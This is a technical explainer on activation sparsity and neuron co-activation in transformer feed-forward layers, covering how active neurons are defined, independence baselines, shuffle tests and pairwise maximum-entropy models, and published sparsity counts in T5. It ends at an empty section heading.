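# Activation sparsity and neuron co-activation in transformer feed-forward layers

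## What counts as an active neuron

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. The two main parts of each block are attention, which mixes information between the vectors of different tokens, and the feed-forward layer (often called the MLP), which then transforms each vector separately through a wide hidden layer of units called neurons. On any one token, many neurons have an activation of zero or close to it, and the share of such neurons is the layer's activation sparsity. Co-activation is when two or more neurons are active on the same token.

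Activation sparsity and neuron co-activation both depend on which neurons count as active. In some networks, inactive neurons have an activation of exactly zero, which leaves little choice about the definition. Most current language models have no such zeros, so researchers have to choose a cut-off.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

Let $x$ be the vector of $d$ numbers that enters the layer for one token, and let the layer have $m$ neurons. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, put the usual ratio of $m$ to $d$ at three to five. Neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $k_i$, a vector of output weights $v_i$, and an activation $a_i$, a single number that changes from token to token. In the original design

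$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=\phi(k_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. (Some models add constant bias terms, which make no difference here.) The layer takes the dot product of the input with each neuron's input weights, passes the result through $\phi$, and adds up the output vectors in those proportions. A neuron with $a_i=0$ contributes nothing to the sum, so deleting it would leave the layer's output for that token unchanged.

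In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the sum as a kind of lookup. They call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. The key matches some pattern in the text so far, the activation measures the strength of the match, and the layer adds the value in proportion to the activation. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and had graduate students examine the 25 stretches of text that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range. But the students saw only the text that produced each neuron's strongest activations. A neuron can also be weakly active on many tokens unrelated to its pattern, and whether those tokens count depends on the definition of "active".

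### Which activation functions give exact zeros

The table compares four choices of $\phi$. In it, $z$ is the dot product $k_i\cdot x$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Function | Formula | at $z=-3$ | at $z=-1$ | at $z=2$ | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | for all $z\le 0$ |
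| Squared ReLU | $\max(0,z)^2$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | for all $z\le 0$ |
| GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | −0.004 | −0.159 | 1.954 | only at $z=0$ |
| SiLU (or Swish) | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | −0.142 | −0.269 | 1.762 | only at $z=0$ |

ReLU and squared ReLU switch a neuron off when its input is negative, setting its activation to exactly zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU as a smoothed ReLU. GELU and SiLU shrink negative inputs without setting them to zero, so, apart from rounding, their activations are almost never exactly zero.

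Gated layers change the form of the activation itself. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which each neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies the two results after passing one of them through a nonlinearity. With SiLU as that nonlinearity the layer is SwiGLU:

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x).$$

The second factor can be positive or negative. If the first dot product is 4 and the second is −0.6, the activation is about 3.93 × (−0.6), or −2.4, and the neuron pushes the output strongly in the direction opposite to $v_i$. Activations in a ReLU network are never negative, but in a SwiGLU network a negative activation may be one of the largest contributions to the sum, so the sign no longer shows whether a neuron is active.

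SwiGLU's smooth nonlinearity, rather than its gating, removes the exact zeros. Shazeer also tested ReGLU, $a_i=\max(0,g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$, which is gated but gives zero whenever the first dot product is negative. If the input vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the same, ReGLU becomes $\max(0,z)\cdot z$, which is squared ReLU. So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *Primer*, which introduced squared ReLU to transformers.

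A gated neuron also has more parameters, because the layer uses three weight matrices instead of two. Shazeer therefore cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. Comparisons of active counts between gated and ungated models have to account for this difference in the number of neurons.

SwiGLU is the usual choice today. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it. But some current models still use squared ReLU, which produces exact zeros. Zhu and colleagues give NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Modded-NanoGPT, a small open language model, as examples.

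### Four definitions and one vector

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counts a neuron as active if its activation is strictly positive. This is the natural rule for ReLU networks because it needs no tuning and the neurons it excludes contribute exactly zero to the layer's output.

Elsewhere researchers mostly go by size. One option is to set a threshold $\epsilon$ and count the neurons with $|a_i|>\epsilon$. The absolute value matters. *Sparsing Law* (2024) discusses an older version that treats every neuron with $a_i<\epsilon$ as inactive, and objects that with SiLU this throws away sizeable negative activations and harms performance. Another option, top-k, is to keep the $k$ neurons with the largest magnitudes. A third is the top-p rule of Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*,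 which keeps the smallest set $S$ of neurons that holds at least a fraction $p$ of the total magnitude:

$$\sum_{i\in S}|a_i|\;\ge\;p\sum_{i=1}^{m}|a_i|.$$

A hypothetical layer of eight neurons has activations 0.3, −2.5, 0.6, 5.0, −0.1, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.4, and their magnitudes add up to 10. In this example, the threshold is 0.5, $k$ is 3 and $p$ is 0.7.

| Neuron | Activation | Strictly positive | Magnitude above 0.5 | Top-k, $k=3$ | Top-p, $p=0.7$ |
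|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | active | | | |
| 2 | −2.5 | | active | active | active |
| 3 | 0.6 | active | active | | |
| 4 | 5.0 | active | active | active | active |
| 5 | −0.1 | | | | |
| 6 | 1.0 | active | active | active | |
| 7 | 0.1 | active | | | |
| 8 | −0.4 | | | | |
| Active count | | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sparsity | | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |

The top-p column stops at two neurons because their magnitudes, 5.0 and 2.5, add up to 7.5, which exceeds 7. The strictly positive rule is plainly the wrong one for a vector like this, because it includes neuron 7, with 1% of the total magnitude, and leaves out neuron 2, with 25%.

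The other three columns are all defensible, but they respond differently when the vector changes. If every activation doubles, the threshold count rises from 4 to 6, while top-k and top-p select the same neurons as before. A single threshold applied across layers therefore partly measures how large each layer's activations are. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for skipping neurons in SwiGLU layers, addresses this by calibrating a separate threshold for each layer. If instead neuron 4 rises from 5.0 to 50, it accounts for over 90% of the total, and the top-p count falls to 1 although the other seven neurons are unchanged. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that an effect of this kind explains some unusually high sparsity values in their largest Gemma model.

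A more basic limitation of top-k is that the researcher fixes the number of active neurons in advance, so the rule can identify the highest-ranked neurons for a token but can't measure how many are active. It is still useful as an intervention, where researchers zero every neuron outside the top $k$ and check whether the model gets worse. Used this way, it hardly differs from top-p. Szatkowski and colleagues compared the two on the smallest model of each family they studied, and accuracy fell along very similar curves as sparsity rose.

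All four definitions depend only on $a_i$, but each neuron contributes $a_i v_i$ to the layer's output. If neuron 8's output vector has length 10 and the others have length 1, neuron 8's contribution has length 4.0, compared with 5.0 for neuron 4, and it moves from fifth place to second. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) therefore defines activity by the length of $a_i v_i$. Its method searches for the largest cut-off that keeps the error from dropping small contributions within a set limit. The error is the length of the dropped contributions' sum divided by the length of the layer's whole output. This definition is probably closer to what most people want "active" to mean, but it is more work to apply, and much of the literature uses activation values alone.

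### Counts, rates and coverage

Once a definition is in place, every neuron is either active or inactive on every token. Let $s_{it}$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is active on token $t$ and 0 otherwise, for a text of $T$ tokens. Three different quantities come out of this table of ones and zeros:

$$n_t=\sum_{i} s_{it},\qquad r_i=\frac1T\sum_{t} s_{it},\qquad U=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i:\ s_{it}=1\text{ for some }t\}.$$

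The active count $n_t$ is measured per token, the activation rate $r_i$ per neuron, and the coverage $U$ (the share of neurons active at least once) per text.

These measures are easy to confuse, especially in a statement such as "only a quarter of the neurons are active." Consider eight neurons and a text of four tokens, with two neurons active on each token, so that the active count is 2 and the sparsity is 75%. If the same two neurons are active every time, they each have a rate of 100%, the other six have a rate of zero, and coverage is 25%. If each token activates a different pair, with no overlap, every neuron has a rate of 25% and coverage is 100%. An engineer could delete six neurons with no effect on this text in the first case, but none in the second.

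The only fixed link between these quantities is that the average of $r_i$ over neurons always equals the average of $n_t$ over tokens, divided by $m$. Everything else must be measured separately. Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron in the first encoder layer of T5, an encoder-decoder language model, was active over 409,600 tokens. They found no dead neurons, meaning neurons that are never active. The least active neuron was active on about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four. It would very likely have appeared dead in a sample of a few thousand tokens, so coverage figures mean little without the length of the text.

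The number of active neurons can also rise while the percentage falls. When Li and colleagues trained T5 models of different widths, the wider ones had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

Mixture-of-experts models have a different kind of sparsity. Their designers divide the feed-forward layer into separate blocks, called experts, and train a router to send each token to a fixed number of them. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the router chooses 6 of 128 experts for each token, and every token also uses 2 others. Neuron-level sparsity has no fixed number of active neurons, because it depends on the activation values that training happens to produce. It can also occur inside the chosen experts, which use squared ReLU in *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

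### Why the definition matters in practice

Inactive neurons matter to engineers because the system may be able to skip their computation. If $a_i$ is zero, the processor does not have to read $v_i$. If the system can predict that zero in advance, it can skip the neuron's input weights too. Liu and colleagues note that when a model generates text for a few users at a time, moving weights out of memory takes most of the time, so skipping a neuron saves memory reads as well as arithmetic.

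Skipping inactive neurons saves the most computation when they can be identified beforehand. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that computing the activations in full already takes over two thirds of a gated layer's computation. Practical methods therefore predict which neurons will be active, using less computation. Szatkowski and colleagues put the resulting speed-ups at about 1.3 to 1.5 times. Liu and colleagues have since reported speed-ups of up to 1.99 times for text generation, with 70% sparsity in the feed-forward layers. Exact zeros can also save memory in training, where the system must store activations for the backward pass. Zhu and colleagues cut memory per token by about 30% by storing only the non-zero activations, without altering any value.

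Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal parts do, and the definition of an active neuron determines which neurons it has to explain on a given token. In a SwiGLU model, the definition also determines whether strongly negative activations get explained at all. Single neurons remain a serious candidate for the unit of study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's internal vectors using a large set of rarely active features, and finds the neurons nearly as interpretable.

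However, understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a layer. Geva and colleagues found hundreds of neurons active on a typical input. They also converted each neuron's output vector, and the layer's total output, into a prediction of the next token. At every layer, the total's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in at least 68% of cases. The layer's prediction comes from the sum of the neurons' outputs, and 4,096 separate descriptions do not show which neurons tend to contribute together. If neurons are active independently, their individual activation rates are enough to predict how often they are active together. If they are active in recurring groups, it may be better to describe the groups.

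## What independent firing would predict

Two neurons that are each active on 3% of tokens will sometimes be active on the same token by chance. Co-activation is evidence of a relationship between them only if it happens more or less often than chance would produce, so researchers compare it with a baseline. In the equal-rate baseline, every neuron fires independently at the layer's average activation rate. In the own-rate baseline, neurons also fire independently, but each at its own measured rate. The equal-rate baseline is easier to use because it needs only one number, but data can depart from it merely because some neurons are more active than others.

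### How much the active count should vary

Take a layer of $m=3{,}072$ neurons, the width of Shazeer's ungated models, with an average activation rate $\bar r$ of 3%. Under the equal-rate baseline the active count $n_t$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 3,072 tosses of a biased coin:

$$\text{mean}=m\bar r\approx 92,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(n_t)=m\bar r(1-\bar r)\approx 89.4.$$

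The standard deviation is the square root of 89.4, or about 9.5, so nearly all tokens would have between 64 and 120 active neurons.

With unequal rates $r_i$ the count follows a Poisson binomial distribution instead. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give its variance in a form that makes the comparison easy:

$$\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)=m\bar r(1-\bar r)-\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

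The last sum is never negative, so unequal rates can only lower the variance. In the extreme case, 92 neurons are active on every token and the rest never are, so the count is always 92. Milder inequality makes little difference. If half the neurons have a rate of 1% and half a rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 9.4 instead of 9.5. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) describes a more general result from 1956. The statistician Hoeffding proved that the binomial is the most spread out of all such distributions with the same mean.

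Both predictions assume independence. Without that assumption, the variance has an extra term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(n_t)=\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}_{ij}=r_{ij}-r_i r_j,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which neurons $i$ and $j$ are both active. The first sum is the own-rate prediction. If the measured variance is higher than that, the covariances must be positive on average. A variance above the binomial figure implies the same, because the own-rate prediction is never higher than the binomial one.

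Very weak correlations are enough to produce a large excess. If all neurons have the same rate and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance becomes

$$m\bar r(1-\bar r)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

With $\rho=0.01$ the bracket equals 31.7, and the standard deviation rises from 9.5 to about 53. The change is hard to notice in any single pair, where both neurons are active on about 12 tokens in 10,000 instead of 9. But each neuron belongs to 3,071 pairs, and the small excesses add up. In a group of 40 neurons, the same correlation would raise the variance by only 39%.

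Neurons can be dependent even when the variance of the active count is at or below the baseline. Suppose eight neurons form two blocks of four, and each token activates one whole block, chosen at random. The active count is always 4, so its variance is zero, while the own-rate baseline predicts 2. The neurons are perfectly grouped, but the negative covariances between the blocks outweigh the positive ones within them. Strong negative dependence occurs in language models. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) found a neuron that was active on 94.7% of tokens when seven particular neurons were silent, and on 0.5% when all seven were active. Under the top-k rule, the variance is always zero, so the test is uninformative.

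### How often two neurons should coincide

If two neurons fire independently, the expected share of tokens on which both are active is the product of their firing rates, $r_i r_j$. Two neurons that each fire on 3% of tokens should fire together on 0.09%. Two that each fire on 50% should fire together on 25%, almost 280 times as often, even though there is no association between them. A list of the most frequent co-activations will therefore consist largely of hot neurons, which are active on a large share of tokens whatever the text.

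Lift corrects for this by dividing the observed frequency by the expected one. Correlation divides the covariance by the two neurons' standard deviations:

$$L_{ij}=\frac{r_{ij}}{r_i r_j},\qquad \rho_{ij}=\frac{r_{ij}-r_i r_j}{\sqrt{r_i(1-r_i)\,r_j(1-r_j)}}.$$

Neurons that fire independently have a lift of 1 and a correlation of 0. Neuroscientists also compare co-firing with independence. In *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009) write the probability that two cells both fire, when each has firing probability $q$, as $q^2(1+\epsilon)$, which makes the lift $1+\epsilon$.

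The table applies both measures to four hypothetical pairs.

| Pair | Rates | Expected together | Observed together | Lift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hot neurons | 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| Two cold neurons | 3%, 3% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 10 | 0.28 |
| One hot, one cold | 50%, 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 2 | 0.18 |
| Two very rare neurons | 0.01%, 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.01 |

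In the third row, the cold neuron never fires without the hot one. This is the strongest positive association possible at these rates, but the lift is only 2 and the correlation only 0.18. In the last row, a lift of 100 could come from a single coincidence in a million tokens, where 0.01 were expected. Lift is therefore unreliable for rare neurons, and both measures have ceilings that depend on the firing rates. A ranking of pairs by either measure is hard to interpret without the neurons' rates and the number of coincidences.

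### How many neurons should stay unused

Neurons active on one token may also be active on later tokens of the same text. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) measured this reuse in *ReLU Strikes Back* with aggregated sparsity, the share of neurons not active on any of the first $t$ tokens. Under the equal-rate baseline, a neuron is silent on one token with probability $s=1-\bar r$, the layer's activation sparsity, and on $t$ independent tokens with probability $s^t$. At $s=0.97$, about 4.8% of neurons would still be unused after 100 tokens and 1.0% after 150.

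Mirzadeh and colleagues found many more unused neurons than $s^t$ predicts in OPT-6.7B, an open ReLU model, and took this as a clear pattern of reuse. But unequal rates alone would push the result in the same direction. The own-rate baseline gives

$$\frac1m\sum_i(1-r_i)^t\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1m\sum_i r_i\Big)^t=s^t.$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The function here, $(1-r)^t$, is convex in $r$. Intuitively, rarely active neurons stay unused for a long time, and the extra activity of hot neurons can't compensate because each neuron can be used for the first time only once.

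Differences in firing rate can greatly increase the share of neurons that go unused. In the layer where half the neurons have a rate of 1% and half a rate of 5%, 18.6% would be unused after 100 tokens, compared with 4.8% if every neuron fired at the average rate of 3%. After 150 tokens, the shares would be 11.1% and 1.0%. The same difference in rates barely changed the standard deviation of the active count. A measured unused share is evidence that neurons become more likely to fire in a text because they have already fired in it only if it exceeds the prediction based on each neuron's own rate.

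Aggregated sparsity also can't show whether neurons co-activate. Averaged over many texts, it equals the mean of each neuron's probability of staying silent for $t$ tokens, and those probabilities don't depend on which neurons fire together. A layer whose neurons fire in groups can therefore have the same average as a layer without such groups.

### When a token raises every rate

Some tokens may activate more neurons across the whole layer than others. Suppose that each neuron has a 1.5% chance of being active on half of all tokens and a 4.5% chance on the other half, and that neurons fire independently within each half. The average rate is still 3%, but the active count clusters around 46 on one half of the tokens and 138 on the other, and its overall standard deviation is about 47. Every pair of neurons has a correlation of about 0.008 and a lift of 1.25. The excess variance is almost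 as large as in the example with $\rho=0.01$, yet the layer contains no groups, because all pairs are equally correlated.

More generally, suppose neurons fire independently on each token, and neuron $i$ is active on token $t$ with probability $g_t r_i$, where $r_i$ is its overall firing rate and $g_t$ is a shared factor that averages 1 over tokens. The lift of every pair is then the average of $g_t^2$, which equals $1+\mathrm{Var}(g_t)$, whatever the neurons' rates. If the layer contains groups, lifts will be higher within groups than between them. Differences in lift between pairs are therefore evidence of grouping, while a high average lift is very little evidence of it.

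The same difficulty arises in brain recordings, where the firing rates of many cells can rise and fall together. *Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains* proposes using the number of spikes (the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells fire) in each short time window as a rough indicator of overall activity. In a transformer, each token's active count can serve the same purpose.

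### Shuffling the record of activity

Researchers can build a baseline from the data, without deriving a formula, by shuffling the table of ones and zeros that has one row per neuron and one column per token. The simplest method permutes each row separately. Each neuron then keeps its firing rate but fires on random tokens, which reproduces the own-rate baseline.

The count-preserving shuffle also keeps every token's active count. *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* applied such a shuffle to recorded spikes, keeping each neuron's total and each time window's total while scrambling which neurons fired together. A common way to do it uses repeated swaps. Suppose neuron A is active on token 1 but not on token 2, and neuron B on token 2 but not on token 1:

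| | Token 1 | Token 2 | | Token 1 after | Token 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 0 | → | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | → | 1 | 0 |

The swap leaves both neurons' rates and both tokens' counts unchanged, but each neuron now fires alongside different neurons. *Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (2017) explains that after enough swaps, the table is close to a uniform random choice among all tables with the same row and column totals.

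This shuffle cannot change the total number of coincidences, because a token with $n_t$ active neurons contributes $n_t(n_t-1)/2$ coincident pairs, whichever neurons they are. The average number of coincidences per pair is therefore the same before and after shuffling, so the comparison has to use individual pairs or how widely the pairs differ. In the example with two blocks of four neurons, each pair would coincide on about 21% of tokens after shuffling. In the original data, pairs within a block coincide on 50% of tokens and pairs from different blocks on none. In the example where a token raises every rate, the shuffled pairs would have the same lift of about 1.25 as the original ones, so the comparison would correctly show no groups.

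Swapping can be slow, though. Ecologists use the same procedure to test whether species share islands more often than chance predicts, and *A Fast MCMC for the Uniform Sampling of Binary Matrices* (2019) reports that in a classic table of Darwin's finches, only about 3% of the possible two-by-two selections allow a swap. In a feed-forward layer at 3% activity, about one in 590 random selections of two neurons and two tokens would allow a swap. According to *The Babe Ruth Algorithm* (2014), the most common method in ecology begins with 30,000 attempted swaps. In a table of 3,072 neurons and 10,000 tokens, which has over 900,000 active entries, about 50 of those attempts would succeed. A researcher would need many more attempts, or a faster method such as the Curveball algorithm, which exchanges many entries between two rows at once.

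The count-preserving shuffle is also somewhat conservative. When a large group of neurons fires together, it raises the active count, and the shuffle preserves that raised count, so the baseline includes some of the group's effect.

### Shuffling within a text or a token type

Two neurons may often fire together only because both respond to the same kind of text. Suppose computer code makes up 10% of a corpus, and two neurons are each active on 30% of code tokens and on nothing else, independently of each other within the code. Each is active on 3% of all tokens. They fire together on 9% of code tokens, or 0.9% of all tokens, which gives a lift of 10 and a correlation of 0.28, the same figures as for the two cold neurons in the earlier table. But within code the lift is 1, because the neurons fire independently there.

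A researcher can remove this effect by shuffling each neuron's activity only among tokens of the same text, which preserves the neuron's firing rate in each text. The methods below all preserve each neuron's overall rate but differ in what else they preserve.

| Method | Rate within each text | Active count of each token | Runs of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute each neuron over all tokens | lost | lost | lost |
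| Permute each neuron within each text | kept | lost | lost |
| Rotate each neuron within each text | kept | lost | mostly kept |
| Count-preserving, over all tokens | lost | kept | lost |
| Count-preserving, within each text | kept | kept | lost |

Rotation shifts a neuron's activation record by a random number of tokens and wraps the end around to the beginning. *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making* used rotation on recordings from mice because it preserves each neuron's pattern over time while changing which neurons fire together. Preserving that pattern matters if neurons tend to stay active for several tokens in a row, because two long runs that overlap by chance produce many coincidences.

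Shuffling within one token type is stricter. For instance, a researcher can collect every occurrence of the word "the" and permute each neuron's activity only among those occurrences. Any association above the shuffled level can't come from both neurons responding to that word. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* used a similar shuffle for sound, moving a neuron's spikes only between moments when the sound matched the neuron's preferred pattern about equally well.

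A transformer's activations depend on the whole preceding text, and apart from rounding, the same text always produces the same activations. If a researcher holds the entire input constant, the activations don't vary and there is no correlation to measure. The researcher therefore has to choose which features of the input to hold constant, and the choice depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to load neurons into memory together can use the two code neurons' lift of 10 whatever its cause. Someone who claims that the neurons form a unit with its own function needs to show that the association persists when the input is all code.

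### Testing millions of pairs

A layer of 3,072 neurons has $3{,}072\times 3{,}071/2$ pairs, or about 4.7 million. If all the neurons fired independently, testing each pair at the usual 5% significance level would still flag roughly 236,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a pair here would need a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance alone) of about one in 94 million. A plain shuffle test would need more than 90 million shuffles to reach that, since the smallest p-value it can give after $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$.

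It is more practical to compare the whole distribution of lifts in the data with the distribution in a modest number of shuffled copies. Another option is to pick the strongest pairs in half of the texts and measure their lifts again in the other half. Without the second measurement, the selected lifts will be too high on average, because selection favours pairs whose co-firing counts were raised by chance.

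Whether a weak correlation is detectable also depends on sample size. In 10,000 tokens, two independent neurons that each fire on 3% of tokens should fire together about 9 times, give or take 3. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the expected number to 12, which is well within chance variation. In a million tokens, the same correlation would raise it from 900, give or take 30, to about 1,190, which would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples, so the effective sample size is smaller. Tkačik and colleagues estimated that their 189,950 time windows from the retina were equivalent to about 70,000 independent ones.

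### Weak correlations and strong collective effects

Pairwise tests raise a further question: whether the relationships between pairs are enough to describe the layer, or whether larger sets of neurons have relationships that no pair reveals. Neuroscientists have studied this with pairwise maximum-entropy models. The rates and the pairwise coincidences don't determine how often each complete pattern of active and silent neurons occurs, because many distributions agree with them. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches the measurements. It has the form

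$$P(s_1,\dots,s_N)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_i s_j\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A fitting procedure adjusts the $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ until the model reproduces every rate and every pairwise coincidence. With all the $J_{ij}$ at zero, the model is just the own-rate baseline. Physicists know the full version as the Ising model of magnetism.

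In 2006, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues applied the method to the retina in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes, and divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows. At the rates they give, a cell was active in between 0.6% and 9% of windows, comparable to the 3% used here. Ninety percent of the pairwise correlations lay between −0.02 and 0.1. For most pairs, assuming the two cells fired independently was accurate to within a few percent.

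The independent baseline failed badly for the whole population. Seven cells fired together about a thousand times as often as their own firing rates predicted. Ten cells fired together several times a minute, when the baseline predicted once every three weeks. A shared rise in all the cells' rates could in principle produce such large counts, but it wouldn't easily explain why, among patterns with the same number of active cells, those the baseline predicted to be common tended to be rare, and vice versa. A shared factor that multiplied every cell's odds of firing equally would leave the relative frequencies of those patterns unchanged, so the departure from independence also depended on which cells fired together.

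Schneidman and colleagues then fitted the pairwise model to 250 groups of ten cells. The pairwise model needs 55 parameters, compared with 1,023 for a model with a separate probability for each of the 1,024 possible patterns. It accounted for about 90% of the total departure from independence, which they measured as the difference in entropy between the independent model and the data. Weak correlations between pairs were therefore nearly enough to explain the strong collective behaviour, without special relationships among sets of three or more cells.

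Near-zero pairwise correlations therefore do not establish that neurons in a feed-forward layer fire independently, especially when the layer has thousands of neurons. An excess of tokens that activate very many neurons is also not, by itself, evidence that large sets of neurons act as units.

The $J_{ij}$ also differ from correlations. In one example from the retina, two cells had almost no direct coupling in the model ($J=-0.02$, on a scale where activity is ±1) but a correlation of 0.11, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell. The method can remove such indirect associations if the third neuron is in the group under study. In a transformer, even a strong coupling between neurons in the same feed-forward layer would reflect similar responses to the input rather than one neuron's influence on another, because these neurons have no connections to each other.

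The pairwise model's accuracy for large populations is less certain. *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009) reviewed early studies in which the model was about ten times as accurate as the independent model, but left open how it would perform with correlations between distant cells. Tkačik and colleagues used simulation to extend the fit to all 40 retinal cells. In *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, Meshulam and Bialek (2024) describe the predictions as extraordinarily successful in at least some cases, but ask whether that success should generalise. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) offers a more efficient way to fit high-dimensional models, which is guaranteed to recover the correct couplings if the data come from an Ising model.

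A pairwise model of a layer with 3,072 neurons would need about 4.7 million parameters, and no sample could cover the layer's $2^{3072}$ possible firing patterns. Researchers could instead fit the model to small groups of neurons, as they have for the retina, but random groups would be a poor choice because their neurons would rarely fire together. If ten neurons each fired independently on 3% of tokens, all ten would be silent on about 74% of tokens, and most of the remaining tokens would activate only one of them.

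## Counting active neurons in models with exact zeros

In a ReLU or squared-ReLU network, the active neurons are those with activations above zero. Published counts range from about half of a layer's neurons in untrained models to an average of less than one neuron per layer in a model trained with a strong penalty on activity. In most trained models without such a penalty, between 3% and 18% of neurons are active.

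### Early counts in T5

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) made one of the first such counts in *MoEfication*. They fine-tuned four sizes of T5, which uses ReLU, on tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions about a passage, and treated a neuron as active if its output was positive. In T5-Large, which has 4,096 neurons per layer, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons, or fewer than 205. In T5-XLarge, which has 16,384 per layer, 80% of inputs activated less than 3%, or fewer than 492. T5-Small was somewhat denser, with 40% of inputs activating more than 3% of its 2,048 neurons per layer.

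These figures are points on a distribution, so they give an upper limit for most inputs rather than an average. They indicate that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons, but not whether the number of active neurons rises or falls. Better task performance alone did not make a model sparser. When Zhang and colleagues trained a T5-Small to imitate T5-Large, its reading-comprehension score rose from 44.7 to 50.6, but its distribution of active neurons stayed close to that of the ordinary T5-Small.

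These shares were all well below the 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues found in models trained on smaller datasets. An untrained network also has about 50% of its neurons active, so Zhang and colleagues guessed that the earlier models were not fully using their parameters.

Li and colleagues then tracked the share of active neurons during training. Their main model, T5-Base, has 24 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each. Twelve layers are in the encoder, which reads the input, and 12 are in the decoder, which writes the output. They trained it to fill in missing stretches of web text from the C4 corpus. At the start, the weights are random, so each neuron's input is about as likely to be positive as negative, and about 50% of neurons (1,536 per layer) are active. By the end, the average over all layers was 2.7% (about 83 neurons), ranging from 1.1% (34 neurons) in the sparsest layer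 to 12.0% (369 neurons) in the densest. The paper's abstract gives 3.0% for T5-Base, or about 92 neurons.

The share of active neurons varies a lot around the average from layer to layer. With 24 layers of equal width, a single layer with 12.0% of its neurons active contains almost a fifth of all the active neurons in the model, and the other 23 layers average about 2.3%.

The share of active neurons fell mostly early in training and then stayed fairly stable. It was nearly the same on evaluation text as on training text. Li and colleagues also found less than 10% of neurons active in two sizes of BERT, an encoder-only language model, that they trained with ReLU. In a Vision Transformer, which classifies images and has the same layer width as T5-Base, 6.3% of neurons were active, or about 194 per layer. The standard Vision Transformer uses GELU, and Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU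 to count zeros, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Sparse layers also appeared in models that they trained on random images or labels.

### Depth and width

The standard T5 sizes are a poor test of what makes a layer sparse, because the models differ in several ways at once. From T5-Small to T5-Base, for example, the number of layers doubles, the neurons per layer increase from 2,048 to 3,072, and the vectors that enter each layer get longer. Li and colleagues therefore took a standard T5 and changed only its depth or only its width.

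Deeper models were generally sparser. In a 32-layer model, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, or fewer than 31 neurons at T5-Base's width. Every layer of the shallower models had more than 1% of its neurons active.

Widening the layers lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised the count, because the percentage fell more slowly than the width grew. For example, if a layer of 3,072 neurons has 3% active and a layer of 6,144 has 2% active, the count rises from about 92 to 123. If the percentage had halved to 1.5%, the count would have stayed at 92. Larger models are therefore sparser only by percentage, at least when the extra size is width. Estimating how much computation a processor could skip requires the percentage, while explaining what each active neuron contributes requires the count.

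### Squared ReLU in newer models

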